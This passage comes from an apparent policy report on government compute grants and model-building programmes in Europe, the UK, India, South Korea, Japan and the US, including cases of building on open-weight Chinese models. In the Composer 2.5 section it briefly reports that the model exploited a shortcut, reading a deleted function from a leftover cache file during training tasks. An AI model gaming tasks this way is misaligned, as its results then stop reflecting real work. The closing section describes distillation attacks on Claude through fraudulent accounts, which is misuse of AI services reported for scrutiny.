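Grants of around 50,000 GPU hours are suited to adapting existing models. When Arcee's business was tuning other people's models, its 64 H100s would have used up a full Fast Lane grant in about a month. The same grant would not cover a typical training run for a model of only one billion parameters.

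The maximum British grant of a million hours would have covered the training of Arcee's smaller model, Trinity Mini, nearly twice. At the speed Arcee actually got from its chips, the grant would have covered only a little over 60 per cent of the training run for Trinity Large. Arcee's failed first attempts alone would have used up half of it.

Only the EU's maximum Large Scale grant could cover the whole Trinity Large training run, and only on recent chips. Leonardo in Italy, MeluXina in Luxembourg, Karolina in Czechia and Vega in Slovenia have Nvidia A100s, which peak at about 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP per second, just under a third of the H100's speed. On those machines, 2.4 million hours gives 4 to 9 × 10^23 FLOP, or 30 to 70 per cent of that run, and a Fast Lane grant gives at most 2 × 10^22. Chip differences probably make the Indian figure in the table too high as well, since India's pool mixes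 several types. A firm choosing between sites should compare FLOP and slot sizes, because the same number of hours can provide about three times as much computing on one chip as on another.

NAIRR's 5,000 H100-equivalents could complete between 18 and 42 training runs the size of Trinity Large's in a year if they were used for nothing else, but they have to serve researchers across the United States.

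### Who has used the time

EuroHPC awarded 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects between the end of 2021 and January 2026. A node is one server, which may hold several GPUs or none, and EuroHPC had twice as many nodes without GPUs as with them. The total covers all types of user and includes much ordinary scientific simulation, so it does not show how much AI firms received.

IT4Innovations, the Czech centre that runs Karolina, reported that Özgür Uğur of the Turkish company NewMind AI won a EuroHPC prize in 2025 for a paper on AI tools for the legal sector, and that Karolina's GPUs did much of the work. The best-user award went to a researcher at the German company Focused Energy for work on nuclear fusion. The developers of TildeOpen LLM, a language model with more than 30 billion parameters, used LUMI and Germany's JUPITER, which are on the same network, for larger training runs.

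The first six British recipients, named in April 2026, were Prima Mente, Cosine, Cursive, Doubleword, Twig Bio and Odyssey. Prima Mente works on AI for the life sciences with three British universities, and Cosine trains models on old code for defence contractors that cannot send that code to an outside server. At the time, the government was talking to around 30 more firms about AIRR access. The British group is much narrower than India's 237 projects, and most of its companies want a specialised system rather than a rival to ChatGPT.

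Kate estimated that more than 60 per cent of start-ups that ask for computing time in India want to run models for their users (inference), about a quarter want to fine-tune, and only a small remainder train large models over long periods. He also said that training accounts for about 80 per cent of the hours used. These estimates are consistent if a few heavy users take most of the time. Both are one consultant's impressions of the market he works in.

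The least documented part of these schemes is how much of the granted time went unused. The EuroHPC and Indian totals count hours awarded, but a firm that wins 50,000 hours may use only 20,000. In India, the 9.3 million approved hours would keep the 38,000 GPUs on offer busy for about ten days, which suggests that the number of chips has not been what limits ordinary projects. The chips may still have been in use, because providers can sell time to other customers and the total may leave out the grants to the 20 model developers.

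In *The European Union's AI Factories*, a brief for the Berlin think tank interface, Lemke and Schneider (2025) expect that at least some of Europe's factories will be under-used too. Only two of the first 13 are in or near a major centre of AI talent, and regions without experienced engineers may not produce enough firms able to apply. The brief gives no usage data, so this is a forecast.

### Old chips, slow reviews, short grants and cloud incumbents

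Several European machines have old chips, as the A100 calculation shows. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists 15 new AI supercomputers and one major upgrade, which together should raise Europe's AI computing capacity fivefold. Delivery is slow. In January 2026, ten of the 19 factories were waiting for a new system and six were offering an existing machine until its replacement or upgrade arrived. France's Alice Recoque will not arrive until 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). The main exception is JUPITER, which has about 24,000 Hopper chips and ranks among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers. Even a fivefold increase would equal only one year's growth in frontier training compute. These limits hardly matter for fine-tuning, since an old chip does the same work more slowly and the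 user pays nothing for the extra hours.

The complaint about slow review applies mostly to the scientific routes. EuroHPC's published targets of two days, four days and two weeks compare well with the time a small buyer may spend looking for a cluster on the open market. These are only targets, though, and they don't include the wait in the machine's queue. Lemke and Schneider point out that a private cloud customer can pay to get past a bottleneck, which a user of a public machine cannot do, and they think some firms will prefer to pay.

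Short grants are a more serious problem. European grants last at most twelve months, and a firm that needs longer must reapply and wait. In India, Kate said, a seven-day cap on leases creates "real operational risk" for fine-tuning. Trinity Mini's 45-day run would have needed seven leases in a row. Time limits free machines for new applicants, and twelve months is more than enough for one training run, since Trinity Large took 33 days, but firms also need computing time for experiments before the run and for customers after it. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads FSID CORE, a research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, told Singh that developers of foundation models need commitments over several years. He also cited past breakdowns at AIRAWAT, India's AI supercomputer, and argued that guaranteed reliability matters as much as buying hardware. Lemke and Schneider want the factories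 to help successful users move to commercial clouds.

The fourth criticism is that public money ends up with the companies that already dominate computing. Davies and Vipra see this as the main danger of vouchers, which can subsidise incumbents and leave the country as dependent on foreign suppliers as before. The scheme's design makes a difference. India asked providers to bid against one another and has approved 15 of them, and Subbarao credits the bidding for the ₹65 price. A fund that reimburses whatever a firm pays its usual cloud company gives that company less reason to lower its prices. Davies and Vipra recommend protecting computing strategies from industry lobbying, attaching conditions to access and combining the subsidy with action against market concentration.

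A state that owns its machines avoids paying a cloud company's margin and controls who uses the chips, but its largest purchase still goes to an American supplier. Every GPU in the EuroHPC network comes from Nvidia or AMD. Governments can also issue vouchers in months, whereas Europe has waited years for some of its machines.

### Europe's gigafactories

Developers cannot train frontier models on the AI Factories. A 2025 text from the Council of the EU notes that even the most advanced of them, with up to 25,000 chips, allow only "middle-range" models. The EU's remedy is a set of much larger sites called AI Gigafactories, which private consortia would build with some public funding.

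EuroHPC opened the call for tenders on 30 July 2026. It covers up to seven sites in two lots, with up to €10 billion of public money and, the Commission hopes, another €20 billion from private investors. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), Lot 1 is for up to four projects, each with at most €100 million from the EU in a first phase and €400 million in a second. Lot 2 is for up to three larger projects, each with at most €200 million and then €800 million. The EU's share adds up to €5 billion, which member states match. Lot 1 sites must start with about 25,000 advanced chips and grow to 75,000, according to Agence Europe. Lot 2 sites would have up to twice the capacity of today's best AI Factory at first and at least four times later, so the 100,000 chips per site that Stan (2026) reports for all seven sites in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* applies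 only to the second phase of Lot 2.

Under guidance that EuroHPC JU issued before the call, a consortium can ask for a contribution towards its hardware upfront or for regular payments over about five years. Either way, the EU and the member states receive a percentage of the site's computing capacity for five years in return, and each state decides how to allocate its own part. A small firm's access will therefore depend on national rules that do not exist yet. The EU and the host state may each cover up to 17 per cent of the hardware cost. If both paid the maximum and received capacity in the same proportion, a site with 25,000 chips would give the public sector about 74 million GPU-hours a year, eight times the total that India had approved by August 2026.

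The call has not closed. In October, three weeks before the original deadline of 12 November, Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026) reported a postponement to 3 December after no bids had arrived. Bidders for projects of this size usually submit late, so the absence of bids at that point means little. EuroHPC then moved Lot 1 again, to 4 February 2027, to let member states complete their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). On 25 November it also postponed Lot 2, to 30 December, according to ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026). The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had already called the delays "very regrettable" in ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas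 de IA* (2026), and attributed them to the need for several countries and companies to agree on projects worth billions. The selected sites have up to 18 months from signature to start work, so start-ups are unlikely to get any computing time before 2028.

Money is one reason for the hesitation. Only about €1 billion of the EU's €5 billion is available now, which matches the first phase of all seven projects, and the rest depends on an EU budget for 2028 onwards that governments have not agreed. Doubt about demand is another reason. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, relaying interviews by the Reporter portal, says that industry experts see very few companies willing to rent computing power to train their own models. The call asks sites to split capacity equally between training and running models, but those experts put actual demand at about 30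 per cent for training and 70 per cent for running them. Virkkunen replies that the Commission expected four or five candidates and received 77 proposals for 60 locations, but those were proposals to build gigafactories and don't show who will rent them. The public purchase of computing time is partly meant to fill this gap in demand, with the state as a first customer.

European AI firms also worry about who will own the sites. In March, the German AI industry association KI Bundesverband (2026) and a partner organisation urged EuroHPC to exclude any consortium in which a large non-European cloud provider holds a dominant position. The EuroHPC regulation restricts participants from outside the EU where they would harm the EU's security or autonomy. This restriction does not cover hardware, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with the US chipmakers AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to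 secure chips for the consortia.

### Many small grants or a few large ones

Every scheme has to choose between giving many firms a little computing time and giving a few firms a lot. In Singh's report, Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY argues for a few deserving recipients, because returns to scale in frontier models are disproportionate. Subbarao would rather start with many recipients. Researchers on safety and Indian languages would get a basic allocation with little paperwork, and start-ups with products of public value would get an initial grant, with more for those that delivered results. Otherwise, he warns, the hours go to institutions that are already good at writing proposals.

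The figures support Balaji on new general-purpose models. On H100-class chips, the 9.3 million hours that India divided among 237 projects come to between 5 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That would cover four to nine training runs the size of Trinity Large, but an equal share for each project is only 2 to 4 per cent of one run. Most computing also goes on experiments before the final run. At the ratios Denain and Wu found, India's whole allocation would support at most two developers who still had to find their own training recipe, and their models would be like Arcee's, well behind the frontier.

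Most applicants, however, want to fine-tune a model. For a firm working on a legal or medical model, 39,000 hours is a generous grant, and a hundred such firms may do more for the economy than one more mid-sized base model. Small grants also waste little money when projects fail. Support is weakest for mid-sized projects. Lemke and Schneider see a gap between early exploration, which the AI Factories serve well, and the very large runs for which the EU plans its gigafactories. A company that has outgrown fine-tuning and wants to pre-train a model like Trinity Mini needs about half a million hours on good chips within a couple of months. The EU's Large Scale mode and the British grant both offer that on paper, but can deliver it only if the host can set aside several hundred chips for one user at a time.

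## Competitions that fund a few chosen model developers

A government can also pick the developers itself. It sets a target for a new model, invites proposals and gives one or a few winners far more computing time than an ordinary applicant gets. The EU has held two such competitions, and Germany, India, South Korea and Japan have similar programmes.

### Europe's first competition

The European Commission opened the Large AI Grand Challenge in November 2023. Only SMEs established in an EU country could enter, and AI-BOOST's *Large AI Grand Challenge*, the organisers' guide, rules out universities, large companies and consortia. Applicants had to propose a language model of at least 30 billion parameters, trained from scratch, and show they had the expertise to train it on a supercomputer, according to Slator's *Lingua Custodia, Unbabel, Tilde, Textgain Win EC’s Large AI Grand Challenge*.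 Each winner would get €250,000 and 2 million GPU-hours on LUMI or Leonardo, to use within a year. The organisers received 94 proposals, according to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*, and the Commission named the four winners in June 2024.

Two million hours on Leonardo's A100 chips provide about 3 to 8 × 10^23 FLOP, between a quarter and three-fifths of the compute used to train Arcee's Trinity Large. That is enough to train a 30-billion-parameter model on roughly 2 to 4 trillion tokens, with nothing left for experiments. The minimum size therefore pushed winners towards training a fairly large model on little text. Arcee's first model was far smaller but was trained on 8 trillion tokens.

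Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, has achieved the most with its prize. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters for 34 European languages. Because English and a few other languages dominate most training data, Tilde gave all its languages equal weight at the start of training, switched to their natural proportions in the data, and returned to equal weight at the end. It also designed its tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, so that the same text takes a similar number of tokens in any of these languages, which makes the model cheaper to run in Latvian or Estonian. LUMI reports that TildeOpen has a 24 per cent "efficiency" gain over GPT-4o in Latvian, which probably refers to these token counts and not to better answers.

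Tilde got access to LUMI in September 2024, began training in March 2025 and released the model in September 2025. The run covered about 2 trillion tokens on 768 AMD chips and used about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. The table gives average percentage scores from Tilde's own tests of its model against three other open models: the European project EuroLLM, Spain's ALIA and Google's Gemma 2.

| Test | TildeOpen (30bn) | EuroLLM preview (22bn) | ALIA (40bn) | Gemma 2 (27bn) |
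|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | 84.7 | 82.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| Grammar (MultiBLiMP) | 99.0 | 96.4 | 96.7 | 95.7 |
| General knowledge (translated MMLU) | 55.7 | 51.0 | 50.0 | not given |
| National school exams | 66.6 | 62.5 | 62.7 | not given |

The gains are largest in small languages. In Icelandic reading comprehension, TildeOpen scored 85.7 per cent and Gemma 2 scored 70.8. On Albanian exams, TildeOpen beat the better of its two rivals by 20 points. It was slightly behind both European models on easy science questions in western European languages. Gemma 2 is an old model to compare against, since Google had released Gemma 4 by spring 2026. TildeOpen is only a base model and has had no safety training.

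Few people outside Tilde seem to use the model. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, showed 2,126 downloads in a month. Download counts are a crude measure, because one copy can serve thousands of users and automated systems also download copies. Tilde has used the model in its translation product since February 2026, according to its timeline, so the prize produced something customers can buy.

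Lingua Custodia, a French company that processed language for the finance sector, renamed itself Dragon LLM and focused on a new model design. Dragon LLM's *Dragon 3B Base alpha* presents a model with 3 billion parameters, a tenth of the competition's minimum, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. The company reports an average of 73.3 per cent over seven tests, against 71.6 for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and 73.2 for SmolLM3, and says it used three to five times less training data. Its lead over Qwen depends on one test, HellaSwag, on which Qwen did unusually badly; on the other six, Qwen averages 74.4 and Dragon 73.5. Matching these models with much less data would still be a useful result, and the European Commission's *Commission supports breakthrough European AI architecture developed on EuroHPC supercomputers* promotes it as one. The model was downloaded 31 times in a month. The French cloud company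 OVHcloud later bought Dragon LLM and opened an AI laboratory at the same time, according to TechIntelPro's *OVHcloud acquires Dragon LLM and launches AI lab to strengthen generative AI*.

Textgain, a spin-off of the University of Antwerp, used its prize for CaLICO, a model that detects hate speech in all the EU's official languages. Commercial models tend to refuse such text, which makes them poor detectors. Textgain had failed to find investors for the project, according to The Brussels Times' *The Belgian company building the world's first AI model*, so the prize funded work that private investors would not. Techzine's *Belgian Textgain develops LLM to detect hate speech* gave summer 2025 as the expected completion date. Textgain decided not to release the model openly because others could use it to write hate speech, but this also prevents outsiders from testing it. The fourth winner,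 Portugal's Unbabel, is a partner in EuroLLM, which also involves universities and drew on other grants.

### One winner for a frontier model

The Commission launched its next competition, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, in February 2026. It asked for a single model with at least 400 billion parameters that would outperform the state of the art on a range of tasks. According to CINECA's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026), a private company had to lead, and entrants had to be established in the EU, be under EU control and have a record of developing models with more than 100 billion parameters. The model had to have open weights and comply with the AI Act. Consortia could enter this time.

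In June 2026 the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Milan company Domyn, to build an open model in all 24 official EU languages (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). Domyn's partners are two institutes of Fraunhofer, the German research organisation. The prize is up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for one year (EuroHPC JU, 2026), which Domyn (2026) calls one of the largest allocations of AI computing the EU has ever made.

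JUPITER and MareNostrum 5 together have about 28,500 Hopper chips. If the consortium got 2.5 per cent of these for a year, it would have about 700 chips, or 6.2 million GPU-hours. At Epoch AI's range of utilisation, that would provide between 3 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^24 FLOP. This is roughly three to six times the compute used to train Trinity Large, and between 1/150 and 1/60 of that used to train Grok 4. EuroHPC's older machines would add somewhat more, but the total would still be close to or below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

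Marchandon reports in *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year* that Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, argues Europe already has enough computing power, because training a frontier model takes far less of it than serving hundreds of millions of users. Serving users may well take more, but this allocation is still smaller than what the leading laboratories use for their training runs. The prize can support the training of a good open model, but beating the best current systems would require a very large gain in efficiency or a lot of computing power from elsewhere.

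Domyn also has computing power from elsewhere. *Milan’s Domyn raises over $1bn Europe’s largest AI round, mostly in debt* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company has raised about $1.1 billion, nine-tenths of it debt, mainly for Colosseum, a supercomputer in southern Italy with 5,760 Nvidia Blackwell chips. If a Blackwell chip does twice the work of a Hopper, all of Colosseum could match the year's prize in a little over three weeks. Domyn may be unable to spare the machine for that long because it has customers and lenders to satisfy, but the prize is clearly not its only way to train a large model.

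Training had begun by late October 2026, and the consortium plans to present the model in June 2027, according to Portfolio's *Bármikor lekapcsolhatják Európát az Egyesült Államok gigacégei* (2026), which draws on a Financial Times interview with Sharka. 葉 (2026), in *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘*, puts the model's size at about 500 billion parameters. Sharka has promised a fully reproducible model trained from scratch. In June 2026, he expected the first data agreements with governments within weeks.

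Domyn has worked at this scale before, though it sells mostly to banks, governments and industry. heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model* lists models of 10, 355 and 263 billion parameters. Domyn says it took the 355-billion-parameter model, already trained on 11 trillion tokens on Nvidia's cloud, and continued pre-training it on another 2 trillion. Stanciuc notes that Domyn compared its larger model with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024.

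An entry rule of 400 billion parameters is a doubtful target in any case, because parameter count measures how much a model stores and is a poor guide to how well it works. In September 2026 the Spanish company Multiverse Computing released Quasar, a 438-billion-parameter model that works in English and Spanish. Multiverse Computing (2026) reports that Quasar scored 43 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the highest for a European model in the comparison and well above the 30 of Mistral Medium 3.5. Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter Qwen model had scored 52 a month earlier. Quasar's size also does not show that Multiverse can pre-train at this scale, because the company specialises in compressing models.

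### Programmes in Germany, India, South Korea and Japan

Germany funded a single consortium. The economics ministry gave the SOOFI project €20 million until July 2026, according to TU Darmstadt's *AI for Europe*. The German AI association leads the consortium, which includes universities, research institutes and two start-ups, ellamind and Merantix Momentum. Fraunhofer IIS's *Soofi* describes their first model, Soofi S, as a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, trained on 27 trillion tokens, mostly in German and English. Training took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, only slightly more than for TildeOpen, but used 13 times as much text. TU Darmstadt says the base model matches or beats international models of similar size in both languages.

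India has selected 20 proposals, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*. Twelve are for large multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, and eight are for small language models. The start-up Sarvam AI has released models of 30 and 105 billion parameters, Gnani.AI a speech-to-speech model, Avataar AI a video generator, and BharatGen a set of multilingual models. The government listed these four developers' models as examples in August 2026, so the other 16 developers may have produced models too. Developers keep the intellectual property, whereas the EU's Frontier winner must publish its weights.

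South Korea runs a knockout contest for model developers. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the start-up Upstage, and planned to spend about 530 billion won (some $380 million) on chips, data and staff. The models were meant to reach 95 per cent of the performance of leading foreign models. The ministry reviews the teams about every six months and plans to finish with two. At the first review, in January 2026, it kept LG, SK Telecom and Upstage and dropped the other two. It dropped Naver because the company's model reused a component from Alibaba's Qwen, so the ministry did not accept the model as an independent design. The three remaining models had between about 100 billion and 519 billion parameters. The ministry then reopened the contest and gave a place to another start-up, Motif Technologies.

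Japan's GENIAC programme, which the economy ministry started in February 2024, pays part of developers' computing bills in rounds of roughly half a year. It backed 10 organisations in the first round, 20 in the second and 24 in the third, which began in mid-2025. A subsidiary of the Japanese company Preferred Networks used the first round to train PLaMo-100B from scratch, with 100 billion parameters and about 2 trillion tokens. This training run used about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the amount used for Trinity Large. The company reported that the model beat GPT-4 on Jaster, a set of Japanese-language tests. Later rounds included more specialised models, such as those for driving and drug discovery.

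The table sets the programmes side by side.

| Programme | Public support | Winners | Models | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Large AI Grand Challenge | €250,000 and 2 million GPU-hours each | 4 SMEs | 30bn (Tilde), 3bn (Dragon LLM), CaLICO (closed) | 2,126 and 31 downloads in a month; Tilde's translation product |
| EU, Frontier AI Grand Challenge | Up to 2.5% of EuroHPC for a year, roughly 6 million GPU-hours | 1 consortium | About 500bn, due June 2027 | Not yet released |
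| Germany, SOOFI | €20 million | 1 consortium | 30bn, 3bn active | Not given |
| India, foundation models | Subsidised computing and other support | 20 | 30bn and 105bn (Sarvam), plus speech and video models | Not given |
| South Korea | About 530 billion won planned | 5 teams, 3 after the first review | About 100bn to 519bn | Not given |
| Japan, GENIAC | Part of computing costs | 10, 20 and 24 by round | 100bn (PLaMo) and many others | Not given |

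Scores for the funded models are much easier to find than data on their use. The one programme with download figures shows very little outside demand, although both of its open models are only base models.

### Whether the winners are SMEs

The winners of the 2024 competition were SMEs because the rules admitted only SMEs. In South Korea, LG and SK Telecom belong to two of the country's largest business groups. Stanciuc puts Domyn's annual recurring revenue in the tens of millions, so Domyn could legally be an SME despite its billion dollars of new funding, provided its staff is small enough.

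The Frontier competition required a record of developing models above 100 billion parameters. This would have kept Tilde and Dragon LLM from leading a bid, since the larger of their models is less than a third of that size. *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, from the European Digital SME Alliance, invited small firms to take part, which they could have done as consortium members. Domyn's two known partners, however, are research institutes.

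### Picking winners

Scale is the best argument for choosing a single developer. The four winners in 2024 shared 8 million GPU-hours. A single developer could have used that for one or two training runs the size of Trinity Large, but the four projects produced a 30-billion-parameter base model, a promising 3-billion-parameter one and a specialised classifier. *Sovereign Compute*, from the newsletter aicentral, argues that frontier AI takes more concentrated computing power than Europe's private markets have assembled. It also argues that private developers postpone work on smaller languages, and that investors who want to sell can override promises of independence. Its example is Germany's Aleph Alpha, which the Canadian company Cohere bought in April 2026.

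The argument is weaker if the goal is a useful model for speakers of small languages. TildeOpen did well in Icelandic and Albanian using a small fraction of EUROPA's computing time. A large model in 24 languages may do better still, but it will cost more to run, and most of Tilde's customers need translation rather than a general assistant.

aicentral also points out that the EU has no fallback if EUROPA fails. A consortium with one year of computing time has limited room for technical trouble like Arcee's. South Korea's contest spreads this risk by funding several teams and dropping the weakest, at the price of paying for models that it then abandons. Reviews every six months may also tempt teams to train for the tests.

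One risk is that the same companies keep winning. Domyn says it has worked with CINECA, the Italian centre that hosts Leonardo, since 2024. EuroHPC JU's *Domyn Edge* records that it received 5 million hours on Leonardo from July 2025 for a model of only 4 billion parameters. The page lists these as node-hours, which would equal 20 million GPU-hours, but EuroHPC probably meant GPU-hours, since the finished model took only about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Even then, Domyn got two and a half times as much as each of the 2024 winners, outside any grand challenge. The grant helped it build the track record that the Frontier competition required. Fraunhofer's two institutes had likewise taken part in SOOFI before joining EUROPA. The Commission can justify favouring experienced developers because experience is the best protection against a failed run, but newcomers can gain that experience only through an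 earlier grant or a lot of private money.

Political judgement also seems to have affected the award, which Trabucchi called a geopolitical decision in the Italian business daily Il Sole 24 Ore. Clubic's *24 langues, 400 milliards de paramètres* suggests that Domyn beat France's Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, because it runs models on customers' own machines, has a partnership with Fraunhofer and has its own chips. It also cites European alarm after the US temporarily cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models. These reasons are plausible, but they come from a journalist. The Commission's announcement cites Europe's capacity to build advanced AI on its own infrastructure and gives no scores for the bids. Independence is also limited here because Domyn's backers include G42 of Abu Dhabi, although a minority stake would not break the rule on EU control.

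By the autumn, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and national leaders had begun to argue that Europe could benefit from AI without building the leading models, according to mitk.am's *Եվրոպայի առաջնորդները հրաժարվում են առաջատար արհեստական բանականության մրցավազքից* (2026). Max Junestrand, who heads the Swedish legal AI company Legora, called the hope of a competitive European frontier laboratory wishful thinking. Mistral replied that giving up would be a strategic mistake, because much of the value stays with whoever creates the technology. UNN's *EU official sounds the alarm over Europe falling behind in AI* reports that Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's envoy for industrial AI, wants public money for using AI in sectors such as health care and manufacturing.

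Sharka replies that a company with the best factories in the world still cannot produce anything if a supplier cuts the power. He told the Financial Times that Europe's real bottleneck is cautious technology buyers who prefer established Silicon Valley suppliers, a problem that computing time cannot solve. The Commission is also preparing a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund that could buy stakes in AI companies, according to CursDeGuvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos*. The Commission would then be choosing companies as well as models, and would have a financial interest in whether they succeed.

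## Lower-cost routes: shared models, pooled computing and cloud-market rules

Most smaller developers will not win a competition or a large grant of computing time. They can still cut their costs by starting from another developer's weights, training on a stronger model's answers or sharing a training run with others. Governments can help without supplying chips, because they set the rules under which firms buy computing time and data.

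### Continuing from a downloaded model

One well-documented case is Composer 2, a coding model that the American company Anysphere released in March 2026 for its programming tool, Cursor. Anysphere started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of which are active for each token. Anysphere added data, programming tasks and a great deal of computing, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026).

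The team chose the base model by comparing how well candidates predicted Cursor's own code, how much they knew about programming, and how efficiently they would run. It then continued pre-training the model on text that was mostly code. To test whether this stage mattered, the researchers gave copies of a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of continued pre-training, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The copies that predicted code better also scored higher in reinforcement learning.

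In Composer 2's reinforcement learning, each attempt at a programming task ran on its own virtual computer, so this stage needed many ordinary processors as well as GPUs. It also needed a large supply of tasks. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for the next version, Composer 2.5, according to its *Introducing Composer 2.5*. In some of them, the model had to rebuild a feature that had been deleted from a working program. In one case it found the deleted function's signature in a leftover cache file, so the developers had to watch for such shortcuts.

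The table gives percentage scores for the base model, Composer 2 and two leading closed models of the time. Scores in brackets are those reported by each model's developer. The rest come from Cursor's tests, except Opus's 58.0 on Terminal-Bench, which comes from a public leaderboard.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 (base) | Composer 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench (Cursor's own tasks) | 36.0 | 61.3 | 58.2 | 63.9 |
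| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 47.3 (50.8) | 61.7 | 58.0 (65.4) | 66.5 (75.1) |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (fixing software bugs) | 65.1 (73.0) | 73.7 | 75.8 (77.8) | 76.8 |

The gain is largest on CursorBench, which outsiders cannot check. Cursor built it from its own engineers' work and trained the model in the same software it used for the test. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored less than one point above what Moonshot had reported for the base model. Extra training therefore seems to help mostly on the work a firm trains for, which suits a specialist firm.

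The downloaded base supplied only a minority of the computation behind Cursor's models. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) cites Cursor employee Lee Robinson as saying that roughly a quarter of the training came from the base. For Composer 2.5, Cursor puts its own share at 85 per cent of the compute. Cursor therefore used about three times the base's compute on the first model and nearly six times on the second. Both figures are far above the threshold in EU guidance, which treats a firm that modifies a model as the provider of a new one when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

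A bigger saving probably came from the experiments that Moonshot had already paid for. Denain and Wu found that most of a developer's computing bill goes on work before the final run, and a firm that downloads a finished base model skips the work that went into building it.

Few firms have Anysphere's means. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 at an implied value of $60 billion, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. A smaller firm can take the same steps with a smaller base model and fewer tasks, but it must accept that model's design and start some months behind the best closed models. Anysphere itself is moving on from this approach and is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division, using ten times as much compute.

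### Dependence on Chinese models

Anysphere did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2. Moonshot's employees found the connection by examining the model, and Anysphere's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". Anysphere did have a commercial licence through Fireworks AI, which runs the model for it.

*House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, wrote to Anysphere and Airbnb about their use of Chinese models. Airbnb had built a customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen, which Airbnb's chief executive called "fast and cheap".

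The chairs published their objections on 20 November. In the joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party compare the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers kept buying because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. The committees expect the models to be harder to trace than the equipment, because anyone can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product. They also note that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

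According to the committees' report, 60 per cent of the tokens that American users requested in August 2026 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees also reported that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, points out that the OpenRouter data leave out firms that run models on their own machines, and that the committees did not estimate the cost of self-hosting. OpenRouter's customers also choose to shop around for models, so they are unlikely to be typical of American businesses.

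Uren finds the security argument vague because flaws that ordinary tests miss could exist in any AI system. The delivery company DoorDash told the committees that it treats the outputs of such models as untrusted and uses overlapping safeguards.

The argument about dependence is stronger, although dependence puts a small developer at risk in only two ways. One is that new versions may come with worse licences or stop altogether. Releases have continued so far, and Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, a day ahead of schedule. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* explains China's support for open models partly as a hedge against American chip controls.

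A firm that builds on a shared model also depends on what its customers and governments will accept. The chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts, so a start-up that built its product on Qwen might have to rebuild it before it could sell to a federal contractor. South Korea dropped Naver from its national contest over a reused Qwen component. Anysphere told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models. A firm that switches models can keep its data, tasks and tests, but it has to pay for the continued pre-training and reinforcement learning again.

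The committees found that no American open-weight model competes at the price and performance customers want. They propose a national initiative that would combine public computing power, shared testing facilities and lawful access to leading American models for training. An industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August similarly describes open-weight models as essential to widening access and encouraging competition.

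### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation can be cheaper still. A firm writes many questions, pays a stronger model's provider for the answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. It can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's attempts or to create tasks for reinforcement learning. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper versions for customers.

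Leading providers' terms forbid customers from using their models' answers to train a competing model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of breaking its terms through more than 16 million exchanges with Claude from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it says the developers used resellers that spread the traffic over many accounts. MiniMax's requests focused on coding and the use of software tools. Anthropic says that when it released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

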